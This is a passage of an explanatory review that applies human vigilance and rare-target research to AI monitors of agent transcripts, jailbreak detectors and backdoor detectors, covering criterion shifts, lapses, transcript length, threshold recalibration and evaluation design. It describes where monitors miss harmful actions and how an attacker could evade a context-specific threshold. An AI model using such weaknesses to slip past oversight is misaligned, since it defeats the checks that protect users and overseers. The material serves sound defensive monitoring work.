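The first part describes attentive trials, in which the observer compares the stimulus with a threshold k. The noise in the observer's perception is σ. The second part describes lapses, which happen on a share λ of trials and in which the observer guesses yes with probability g.

A higher threshold moves the curve to the right, more noise makes it less steep, and lapses lower its upper end. In the table's example, a non-target has a strength of 0, a faint target 2 and an obvious target 5. At the start of the watch, k is 1.5, σ is 1 and there are no lapses.

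| Change | Yes to non-target | Yes to faint target | Yes to obvious target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 69% | 100% |
| Threshold rises to 2 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| Noise rises to 1.5 | 16% | 63% | 99% |
| Lapses on 10% of trials, always answering no | 6% | 62% | 90% |

With faint targets alone, extra noise and lapses have almost the same effect on hits. Obvious targets tell them apart.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) fitted psychometric curves to the first and last blocks of a visual task completed by 99 young adults. They found evidence that observers became stricter about reporting a signal, lost some sensitivity and had more lapses. Summing up this and later work, Gyles and colleagues attribute most of the fall in detections to the stricter criterion, and note that even a real loss of sensitivity may reduce detections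 only slightly.

### The loss of sensitivity in later experiments

The evidence for a loss of sensitivity has weakened since 2021. Klein and Feltmate describe a large study in which A′, a measure of sensitivity, fell significantly over time. It also fell significantly in their own experiment, from 0.905 to 0.886. Román-Caballero and colleagues fitted psychometric curves to the large study's data and found more lapses instead of lower sensitivity. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) replicated the experiment with a preregistered analysis plan. Criterion shifts and lapses again accounted for most of the decline.

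*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test. In it, 356 people saw pairs of small marks in flickering noise, 40 times a minute, and had to report when the gap between the marks exceeded a set size. The researchers designed this task, which is fast and relies on a remembered standard, to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but the data gave decisive evidence against one. As the watch went on, people became stricter about what they reported, lapsed more often and were less likely to guess yes during a lapse. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, and traced that result to a badly specified model.

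People may even get better at telling signals from noise as a watch goes on, at least while they are paying attention. Gyles and colleagues asked 180 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, they saw four three-digit numbers representing activity on a network. The numbers averaged 490 when activity was normal and 510 when it was malicious, with a standard deviation of 20, and one update in five was malicious. Between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, lapses of attention rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, and the chance of guessing that activity was malicious during a lapse fell from 70% to 56%. But people also estimated the average of the four numbers more accurately. On attentive trials, d′ calculated from the fitted averages rose slightly, from 1.51 to 1.56. These changes largely cancelled out, and the hit and false-alarm rates each fell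 by only about one percentage point.

Parasuraman's distinction has also had mixed support. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026), accuracy fell over time, but people did about equally well overall whether or not they had to rely on a remembered standard. False alarms did show some differences in the direction he would have expected.

Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses or near-zero false alarm rates can make sensitivity look lower than it is. But they think it is unjustified to reject sensitivity losses for every kind of task, and they recommend using methods that avoid these artefacts to repeat the comparisons that Parasuraman and See made. Their caution is reasonable because the newer experiments cover only a few tasks, and many of the watches were far shorter than Mackworth's two hours. However, the 2026 result is strong evidence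 against a loss of sensitivity in fast, demanding tasks, where it once seemed best established.

### Which tasks can settle the question?

Swets and Kristofferson had already listed the main requirements in 1970. They recommended signals weak enough to give a d′ between 1 and 2, false-alarm rates above about 2% and, if possible, whole ROC curves. Psychometric curves also require some obvious targets, to reveal lapses.

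Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a task in which images follow one another continuously. Most stay on screen for 0.8 seconds and about one in ten for 1.12 seconds, and people respond only to the longer ones. Older tasks used much longer watches, but in this one the hit rate drops within about three minutes, so an experimenter can measure the decline several times in one session. False alarms have been rare in this task too, so Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest increasing their number by making targets more common or by changing the instructions or rewards. They prefer this task to popular ones in which people press a key for nearly every image and hold back for the rare target, because errors in those tasks may come from a failure to stop a habitual movement.

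*Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task but required viewers to answer "short" or "long" for every image, which separates a decision that the image was short from a failure to respond. Over successive five-minute blocks, hits and false alarms both fell, the criterion c rose, and sensitivity d′ did not change reliably. Missing answers became more common but did not cause the shift in c. Viewers had to compare about 36 images a minute with a remembered duration, so by Parasuraman's rule d′ could well have fallen. An inattentive viewer might still press "short" out of habit, so requiring an answer does not fully separate decisions from lapses of attention.

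Such designs may remove the features that make a vigilance task a test of sustained attention. Jerison raised this objection to advice he recalled from Don Norman, another psychologist, to change vigilance experiments so that observers would make more false alarms. A person who must answer every second or two doesn't have the long, uneventful waits that Mackworth's observers had. Klein and Feltmate recommend using both kinds of experiment, since no single one combines good measurement with realistic conditions.

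### Why observers change

Measuring d′, c and lapses describes the decline without explaining it. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for all the findings. Smilek had co-written the 2016 challenge to sensitivity loss. Four explanations are prominent, and they have different implications:

| Explanation | Sensitivity while attentive | Criterion | Lapses |
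|---|---|---|---|
| The task uses up mental resources | Falls, especially in demanding tasks | No particular change | May increase |
| Boredom leads to mind-wandering | Stays the same if attention leaves completely | No particular change | Increase |
| The effort stops seeming worthwhile | Falls if people divide their attention | May become stricter | Increase |
| People learn that targets are rare | Stays the same | Becomes stricter | No particular change |

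Some evidence supports the idea of depleted resources. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which performance fell further when the task was more demanding or people had slept too little. Fraulini and colleagues add that blood flow in the brain slows during a watch, and slows more in tasks that require people to remember a standard. But blood flow might also slow because people are putting in less effort. Depletion should also reduce sensitivity, and the recent curves show little such loss.

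The second explanation is that the task demands too little. As a watch goes on, people report more thoughts unrelated to the task, and *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) links these thoughts to the decline in performance. Making a task more engaging or varied can help. Too much and too little demand may both harm performance. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, performance fell at low and high mental load but not at moderate load, although later studies did not always reproduce this result.

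Some theories assume that people's capacity stays the same, but that as the watch continues they weigh the value of doing it well against that of thinking about something else, often without being aware of it. A closely related theory holds that they gradually lose control over where their attention goes. If attention divides between the task and other thoughts, perception becomes noisier and d′ falls, just as it would if resources ran out. The criterion may also change. In most vigilance tasks, people press a key to report a target and otherwise do nothing, so a person who wants to save effort has a reason to report fewer targets.

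The last explanation is based on expectation rather than fatigue or boredom. James Deese suggested in 1955 that observers use what they have seen so far to predict how often targets will appear. In 1978 Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people tend to report too many targets at first, then cut back until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets. Their criterion becomes stricter while their discrimination stays the same. This is partly a correction if they began by overestimating how common targets were. Craig blamed poor training for the initial error, so people who know the true rate from the start should show less of a shift.

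Depletion and divided attention can both lower d′, so a drop in d′ doesn't show which is responsible, but testing whether feedback prevents the decline might. If resources run out, feedback could make people try harder throughout, but their performance should still decline over time. If people are choosing how much attention to give, feedback could keep them from giving less.

In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had 595 students watch for a briefly flashed 0 among normal and reversed Ds for nine minutes. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the first four blocks, but only half saw their accuracy. Without feedback, d′ fell by 0.17 per block, or about 0.7 over the whole task. With feedback, it fell by only 0.03 per block. The difference is hard to explain if the task simply uses up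 resources, since both groups had the same rest. Earlier experiments found that even false feedback helped, which suggests that feedback works by keeping people engaged rather than by teaching them to recognise targets.

The result is weaker evidence about whether perception itself got worse. Robison and colleagues calculated d′ from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per block, and replaced false-alarm rates of zero with 1%. If a student made no false alarms in any block, every lost hit would count as lower sensitivity, even if the cause was a stricter criterion or a lapse. Repeating the experiment with characters that range from barely visible to obvious would show whether the feedback had prevented a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion or lapses.

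## Rare targets and what human monitoring suggests for long transcripts

Targets in vigilance tasks are usually rare, and rarity itself causes misses, even at the start of a watch. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows where one disk was slightly larger. These rows made up between 2% and 36% of all rows, depending on the condition. Observers detected a larger share of the targets when targets were more common, but they also raised more false alarms, as they would if they had loosened their criterion.

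A monitor could miss a single harmful action in a long transcript because the transcript is long or because harmful actions are rare. Research on people shows how to separate these two effects, although some of the causes of human misses have no counterpart in a language model.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found a similar rise when people searched simulated X-ray images of baggage for guns and knives, mainly because people used a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

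Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in that session. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

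*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets on 1% to 30% of trials with one where targets appeared on 40% to 60%. The criterion (c) was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The corresponding difference in d′ was 0.13, with an interval that included zero. These standard deviations describe variation between people, so 1.80 is not the change in c itself.

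The direction of the shift is well established, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, varied how often targets appeared and found that the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with the target rate, while d′ did not. They proposed that prevalence affects two separate thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to call an item a target and one for how long the person searches before giving up. Someone who gives up before reaching the target will miss it however obvious it is. *Presenting segmented images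 in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography lie in areas the radiologist never searched.

Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears when people watch a constantly changing display, where there is no single search to end. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, attribute the effect in that case to a change in how strongly an item must stand out before people respond.

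### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including having them search in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly and adding other targets that appeared often. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. During the long stretches between bursts, targets were rare and people got no feedback. They kept the looser criterion from the bursts, so they found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

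Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the shift towards a stricter criterion by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. They learn to expect targets if they get feedback during a burst of frequent targets. Feedback that exaggerates misses also loosens the criterion, and in one mammography experiment it made people too ready to report cancer.

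Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, divided each search display in two and separated the parts in space or time, but people still missed too many rare targets.

### When rarity makes people flag more

Other experiments found the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

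This happened even when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent or paid them for it. Making blue dots more common had the reverse effect. The effect of rarity also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

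In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the contradiction to feedback. In their main experiment, 51 people judged similar dots while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. People became stricter about calling a dot blue when they got feedback after every answer and more lenient when they got none, but d′ hardly changed in either case.

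Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, so they say it more. They suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say it less. A criterion learned with feedback can also persist. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who first did the task with feedback did not become more lenient when the feedback stopped.

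The widening effect may occur only when people judge one item at a time. Caruso and colleagues describe tests with road hazards and blood cells in which removing feedback eliminated the shift towards a stricter criterion but did not produce a shift towards a looser one.

### A field trial with 1.2 million women

A missed target harms nobody in a laboratory experiment, but it can in cancer screening. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a randomised trial in England's breast screening programme, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer detected. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both readers will be least attentive for the same women. The researchers therefore had the second reader reverse the first reader's order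 in half of the batches.

The trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers, 37,688 batches and 1,194,147 women. Reversing the order made no significant difference:

| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

The second reader could see the first reader's decision at most centres, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid it.

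As readers worked through a batch, the share of women whom an individual reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% for the first case to 4.6% for the fortieth, but the reader's cancer detection rate did not change measurably. This explains why reversing the order made no difference, since it could help only if detection declined during a batch.

The 2016 analysis could not count missed cancers. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) included cancers that appeared within three years of screening. They followed readers through runs of up to 200 cases with no break of 20 minutes or more. The share of cases recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The researchers found no significant loss of detection and attributed the drop in recalls to a stricter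 threshold.

A stricter threshold should reduce hits, but perhaps by too little to notice. In sessions after a break of at least eight hours, readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women among the first 30 cases and 3.5% from case 91 onwards. If they caught 81% of cancers at first and d′ stayed the same, they would later catch 77%, or about 5% fewer. The fitted trend in detections, which uses the 20-minute definition of a break, is a fall of about 5% over 125 cases, with a 95% interval from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. The data therefore fit a pure threshold shift well, but they don't show that the stricter threshold had no effect on hits.

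In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, however, detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false recalls fell by 19%. The study was observational, so differences between the women whose images were read early and those whose images were read late may have contributed.

These readers could take as long as they liked over each image and choose when to rest, whereas Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief signal whenever it came. A monitor reading a finished transcript is more like the radiologists in this respect, because the evidence doesn't disappear.

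### Which human causes have a counterpart in a language model?

A language model that reads each transcript in a new context shouldn't get worse through fatigue or loss of motivation, as a human monitor can during a long shift. Its weights don't change between transcripts and it keeps no trace of the last one, so it should treat the thousandth transcript of the day the same way as the first. An operator could check this by running the same transcripts in several random orders. If errors depended on a transcript's position in the order, something must be carrying over between transcripts. For example, the software might put several transcripts in one prompt or give the monitor notes on its earlier verdicts.

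The length of a single transcript is a separate variable. A model doesn't get tired as a human monitor does, but it may reason too little about a long transcript. If so, the amount of written reasoning per action would fall as transcripts grew, and requiring more reasoning would restore the lost hits. This is a plausible cause of some misses, since extra reasoning often helped in Martin and Roger's tests. Telling a model the consequences of its verdict is a weak counterpart to motivation in humans, and it slightly shifted the criterion of the judges that Gupta and colleagues tested.

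**Memory load.** A person on watch has to remember what a normal signal looks like. A prompted monitor has its rule in the prompt, but 500,000 tokens may separate the rule from the action it applies to. Relevant facts in the transcript, such as the user's permission to delete a folder, may also be far from the action. An experimenter could keep the transcript length constant and move the rule or the permission closer to the action. If AUROC rose, distance would be part of the problem. If AUROC stayed the same, something else would be causing the monitor's difficulty with long transcripts.

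**Event rate.** When signals come every second, a human observer has little time to judge each one. A language model has no such deadline, since it processes every token however many there are. The closest equivalent is the number of actions it must cover in one verdict with a limited reasoning budget. To test this, an experimenter could compare transcripts of equal length, some with a few actions that produce long outputs and others with many actions that produce short ones. More errors on the transcripts with many actions would suggest that the number of actions matters, though part of the increase could come from combining more scores, as with the maximum rule for probes.

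Martin and Roger found that models can miss obvious harmful commands in long sessions. A person who misses a target through a lapse in attention would probably catch it a minute later, but a model may miss the same command every time. Running the monitor on each transcript several times, with small changes in wording, would distinguish random lapses from consistent blind spots. Graded scores would also help, because a monitor that scores a transcript containing a missed command no higher than a clean one has in effect failed to detect it.

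People learn how common targets are from experience or from instructions, and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that these affect search differently. A language model can be given a base rate in its prompt as an instruction, but this can move its threshold much too far. Its experience could come from training data, examples in the prompt or the transcript itself. After 400 harmless commands, a model might treat the next one as probably harmless too, or, like Levari's students, start to find minor oddities suspicious.

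Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a small recurrent neural network, which processes inputs in sequence, on numbers from two categories, one of which became rare. On a test set where that category was also rare, the network recognised only 61% of its members, but 99% of the inputs it assigned to the category belonged there. The network was biased towards the common category, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found in people. Since it learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, the result fits the pattern Lyu and colleagues found. However, the network had a single hidden unit, so the result is weak evidence about how large language models learn from training data.

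**Early stopping.** A prompted model processes the whole transcript unless the software truncates it, but it may still stop early in its written reasoning, discussing the first suspicious actions and then giving a verdict. A monitor that chooses which files to open can also stop before it reaches the important one. In either case, misses should be concentrated among actions the monitor never mentioned or in files it never opened. If it works through the transcript in order, they should also be concentrated near the end. Martin and Roger's models missed the most in the middle, so early stopping is probably not the main cause of their misses.

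### Tests to borrow from human research

Most experiments on long transcripts add harmless steps around a harmful one, which makes the transcript longer and harm rarer at the same time. Varying the two separately takes at least three conditions:

| Condition | Steps | Suspicious steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Long, same share | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Long, lower share | 100 | 1 | 1% |

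The monitor should score the same single step in every condition, not the whole transcript, because a transcript with ten suspicious steps is easier to flag than a transcript with one. Half of the transcripts should have a matched harmless step in its place. If both kinds of step score lower in the third condition than in the second, rarity has made the monitor count fewer steps as harmful, and if both score higher, rarity has made it count more. A drop in AUROC from the first condition to the second would suggest that length weakens discrimination.

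The share of harmful transcripts in the test set is a separate matter. It can't affect a monitor that reads each transcript afresh.

Tests at every transcript length should include obvious cases to estimate the monitor's lapse rate. If a monitor catches all of 100 obvious cases, its true miss rate on such cases is probably below 3%.

An operator can also insert known harmful cases into live traffic to measure the monitor's current hit rate, which real traffic alone can't reveal because missed attacks go unseen. Airports routinely add simulated threats to X-ray images. Inserted cases might also improve detection by people because they make targets less rare, an idea explored in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. They won't improve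 detection by a monitor that reads each transcript with no memory of earlier ones, so for such a monitor they are useful only for measurement. The inserted cases should resemble real attacks and come with matched harmless cases.

The last suggestion is to divide a transcript into short segments and judge each one with the relevant rule restated. Segmenting images improved people's accuracy in *Presenting segmented images*, though Kunar and colleagues found no benefit from splitting displays. For a model, segments put the rule closer to the action, but they can separate the action from the permission that makes it harmless. Each segment also needs a stricter threshold. With 20 independent segments, keeping false alarms at 1% per transcript requires a rate of about 0.05% per segment.

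The next table shows how much tests on AI monitors support each suggestion. "Analogy" means the argument is based on research with people.

| Suggestion | Support from AI monitors |
|---|---|
| Vary length and the share of suspicious steps separately | Tested for length; analogy for the share |
| Include obvious cases | Tested: models missed some in long sessions |
| Insert known harmful cases | Tested on prepared transcripts; analogy for tracking live traffic |
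| Judge short segments, with the rule restated | Partly tested: frequent checks raised hits, and reminders helped with obvious commands but not subtle ones |

### People who review a monitor's alerts

The research on people applies most directly to the staff who review what a monitor flags. They do get tired, and they learn how common real harm is from the queue they work through, which changes when the monitor's threshold changes.

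Suppose 100 of 100,000 customer-service transcripts are harmful. The monitor from the opening example, with 70% hits and 1% false alarms, sends reviewers 70 harmful transcripts and 999 harmless ones, so 6.5% of alerts are real. Lowering its threshold to get 90% hits raises false alarms to 5.8%, so reviewers receive 90 harmful transcripts and 5,794 harmless ones, and only 1.5% of alerts are real. If reviewers recognise 85% of the harmful transcripts in the first queue but 70% in the second, they will find about 60 in the first and 63 in the second. The lower threshold flags 20 more harmful transcripts, but reviewers find only three or four more and have over five times as many transcripts to read. The reviewers' hit rates are invented, but the drop between them is smaller than the one Wolfe and colleagues measured in 2005.

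A reviewer who often sees one type of violation could overlook another that turns up once a year. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Even so, practice cases should include rare types of violation more often than real traffic does.

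Whether reviewers become stricter or more lenient will probably depend on the feedback they get. Reviewers who quickly learn that most alerts were harmless may start to dismiss real ones. Those who get no feedback, as is likely when "unauthorised" or "deceptive" has no clear definition, may start to treat minor irregularities as violations. Levari's experiments suggest that telling them to be consistent won't prevent this. Having reviewers judge the same old cases every few weeks, mixed in with new ones, would reveal drift in either direction.

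Short practice sessions with many harmful cases and immediate feedback could stop reviewers from drifting towards dismissing alerts. The extra false alarms from this practice may be acceptable if a reviewer's flag only starts a further check, but less so if it suspends a customer's account.

The breast-screening results give reason to doubt that people reviewing alerts need a compulsory break every half hour. Readers who set their own pace showed no clear loss of detection over 200 cases, and they recalled more healthy women again after a break. People reviewing alerts may differ from radiologists, especially if they can't set their own pace. Before fixing a schedule, an operator should therefore record how reviewers' misses on inserted cases and their false alarms vary with position in the queue.

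## When to recalibrate, retrain or change what the monitor sees

When a monitor makes more errors in a new context, its operator can move the threshold, retrain the monitor or change the information it receives. Moving the threshold is easiest, but it works only if the monitor still ranks harmful cases above harmless ones as well as it did before.

### Why a new threshold can't restore lost discrimination

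Suppose an operator rescales a monitor's scores with a function h that preserves their order, so that a higher old score always becomes a higher new one. Doubling every score does this, and so does converting log-odds into probabilities. The ROC curve then stays the same, for these reasons:

1. A transcript's old score S is above a threshold t exactly when its new score h(S) is above h(t).
2. The rescaled monitor with threshold h(t) therefore flags the same transcripts as the original monitor with threshold t, so it has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.
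3. This is true for every t, so every point on the old curve is also on the new one, and the reverse.

Moving the threshold without rescaling anything selects a different point on the same curve. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives a similar proof and extends it to the curve of precision against hit rate.

Recalibration can restore a chosen false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 1% of harmless transcripts in the new context exceed. The hit rate is then the value on the new context's ROC curve at a 1% false-alarm rate. If that is too low, no rescaling of the scores will raise it, and *proxymate* (2026) recommends retraining, adding new input features or switching to another model.

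Some recalibration methods lose a little information. Isotonic regression, a common one, maps the scores through a staircase function, so cases with slightly different scores can end up with the same one. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) explains that this removes points from the ROC curve but keeps those on its outer edge. An operator might then have a threshold that gives 0.2% false alarms and another that gives 3%, but none near 1%. Using the original scores to decide what to flag avoids this problem.

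### Separate thresholds for separate contexts

The proof assumes that the same function applies to every score. Using different thresholds for different contexts can improve overall performance, because it changes how cases from one context rank against cases from another. *Calibration for Stratified Classification Models* (2017) uses a different threshold for each group of cases to improve the ROC curve for all groups combined.

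In the earlier pooling example, d′ was 2 for both chats and coding transcripts, but everything on code scored two points higher. With equal numbers of each and an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, the results are:

| Thresholds | Chats: hits / false alarms | Code: hits / false alarms | Overall hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for both | 2% / almost 0% | 48% / 2% | 25% |
| One for each | 37% / 1% | 37% / 1% | 37% |

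A shared threshold leaves chats almost unprotected. Using a separate threshold for each context raises the overall hit rate by half, without changing how the monitor ranks cases within each context.

An operator who uses separate thresholds has to recognise the context reliably, preferably from something users can't control, such as which product sent the request. If an attacker could get a chat classified as code without changing its score, this monitor would catch only 1% of harmful chats. Each context also needs its own calibration data.

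### A decision procedure

An operator who sees more errors in a new context can find the right repair in six steps:

1. Check that the monitor returns valid answers.
2. Score harmful and harmless cases in the old and new contexts, using the same actions in both where possible, and draw a separate ROC curve for each context.
3. Compare the hit rates at the false-alarm rate at which the monitor will run.
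4. If they agree within a margin chosen in advance, recalibrate.
5. If the hit rate is lower in the new context, try giving the monitor more specific instructions, shorter segments or missing information.
6. If none of these restores the hit rate, retrain the monitor.

The first step matters because a software fault can look like a change in judgment. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reasoning models as monitors under tight limits on output length. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro used all the tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score in 100 attempts. Software that replaces an empty answer with a default score hides this failure. To return valid answers half the time, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 tokens on attack prompts. At limits in between, most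 of the missing scores would be for attacks, which the operator might mistake for weaker discrimination.

The third step uses hit rates because a monitor with a higher AUROC can still catch fewer cases at the chosen false-alarm limit. Gao trained two probes to predict when a model would refuse a request, one in the usual way and the other to rank cases well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. The second probe had a lower AUROC (0.918 compared with 0.934), but at thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms, it caught more refusals (81% compared with 78%) and raised fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory and came from test data that Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt for a 5% limit made the hit rate much worse.

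Recalibration is mostly enough for the detector tested in *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). AUROC was between 0.965 and 1.000 on chat, mathematics and programming prompts, but harmless prompts of different types scored differently, so a threshold set on one type could fail on another. On open-ended summaries, AUROC was only 0.874 because harmless prompts scored closer to triggered ones. A new threshold would restore the false-alarm rate there but would not improve the separation.

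The threshold a monitor adopts after a context change may be better than the old one, so recalibrating doesn't always mean restoring the old threshold. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), added context made models more lenient when checking reasoning. The models had been raising too many false alarms, so balanced accuracy rose in all 15 comparisons.

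In the fifth step, the operator should again compare hits at the same false-alarm rate, because a new instruction may only make the monitor flag more readily. A sensible first test is to tell the monitor what to check, which greatly improved Xu's monitors when the answer was in view. If the monitor does better on short segments, the length of its input was part of the problem. If it does better when shown an email authorising the agent's actions, it was missing information.

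Before fully retraining the monitor, the operator can train a small classifier on some cases from the new context and test it on others. This is a small version of the refitting test that Nieboer and colleagues recommend for medical models. If the classifier does no better than the monitor, the input may lack the evidence needed to decide these cases, and the operator may have to collect other records or require approval for certain actions.

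### A 5% budget on real traffic

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when developers set thresholds on tidy data and then apply them to real traffic. It studied five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Four of the detectors examine the model's internal workings, and one uses only the text. The study ran all five on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of published attacks.

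Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, and then applied to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages. For a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 example prompts, the false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

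With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the true false-alarm rate up to about 9%, but most results were higher. Setting MTK's threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat produced fewer false alarms than setting it on Dolly, so the main problem was the type of prompt.

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on ToxicChat. For their simple linear probe, this brought false alarms on other ToxicChat prompts down to between about 3% and 5%, but the probe also caught fewer attacks:

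| Chat model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold for 5% | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The hit rates are averages over the twelve attack families. Resetting the threshold did not damage the probe. On real traffic with Llama 2, the old threshold caught 95% of attacks only by also flagging a fifth of harmless prompts.

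These results show both a shifted threshold and weaker discrimination. Assuming the old threshold gave about 5% false alarms on Dolly, as intended, the Llama 2 probe caught 95% of attacks at that false-alarm rate when the harmless prompts came from Dolly, but only about 70% when they came from real users. The attacks were the same, so real users' harmless prompts must have been harder to distinguish from them. Part of the difference may arise because the probe was trained partly on other Dolly prompts, which probably made Dolly unusually easy.

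Averages also hide attacks that a detector almost never catches. With Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on one attack family but caught only 0.2% of it at the 5% threshold. With Llama 2, it caught 11% of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. Tolerating slightly more false alarms would solve the problem on Llama 2, so the whole low-false-alarm end of the ROC curve is worth examining, not just one point.

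At the 1% threshold, no detector based on internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although their average AUROCs reached 0.962. Attackers in these tests did not adapt to the detectors. On the other hand, the chat models are old and small, and Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts whether or not they would have produced anything harmful. So the figures don't measure how much harm a current system would let through.

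### How many cases the comparison needs

The number of harmless cases needed depends on how precisely the operator wants to know the false-alarm rate. For a rate p and a 95% margin of error m, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

To estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points, the operator needs 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.003², or about 4,200 harmless cases.

Showing only that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1% takes fewer cases, provided none of them causes a false alarm. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Gao uses the same calculation to find the smallest usable calibration set, which is 59 cases for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit.

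A larger set lets the operator use a lower threshold. The last column shows roughly how many harmful cases the hypothetical customer-service monitor, which catches 70% at exactly 1% false alarms, would catch on average with each threshold:

| Harmless cases | False alarms allowed if the rate must be below 1% with 95% confidence | Approximate hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 61% |
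| 4,200 | 31 | 66% |

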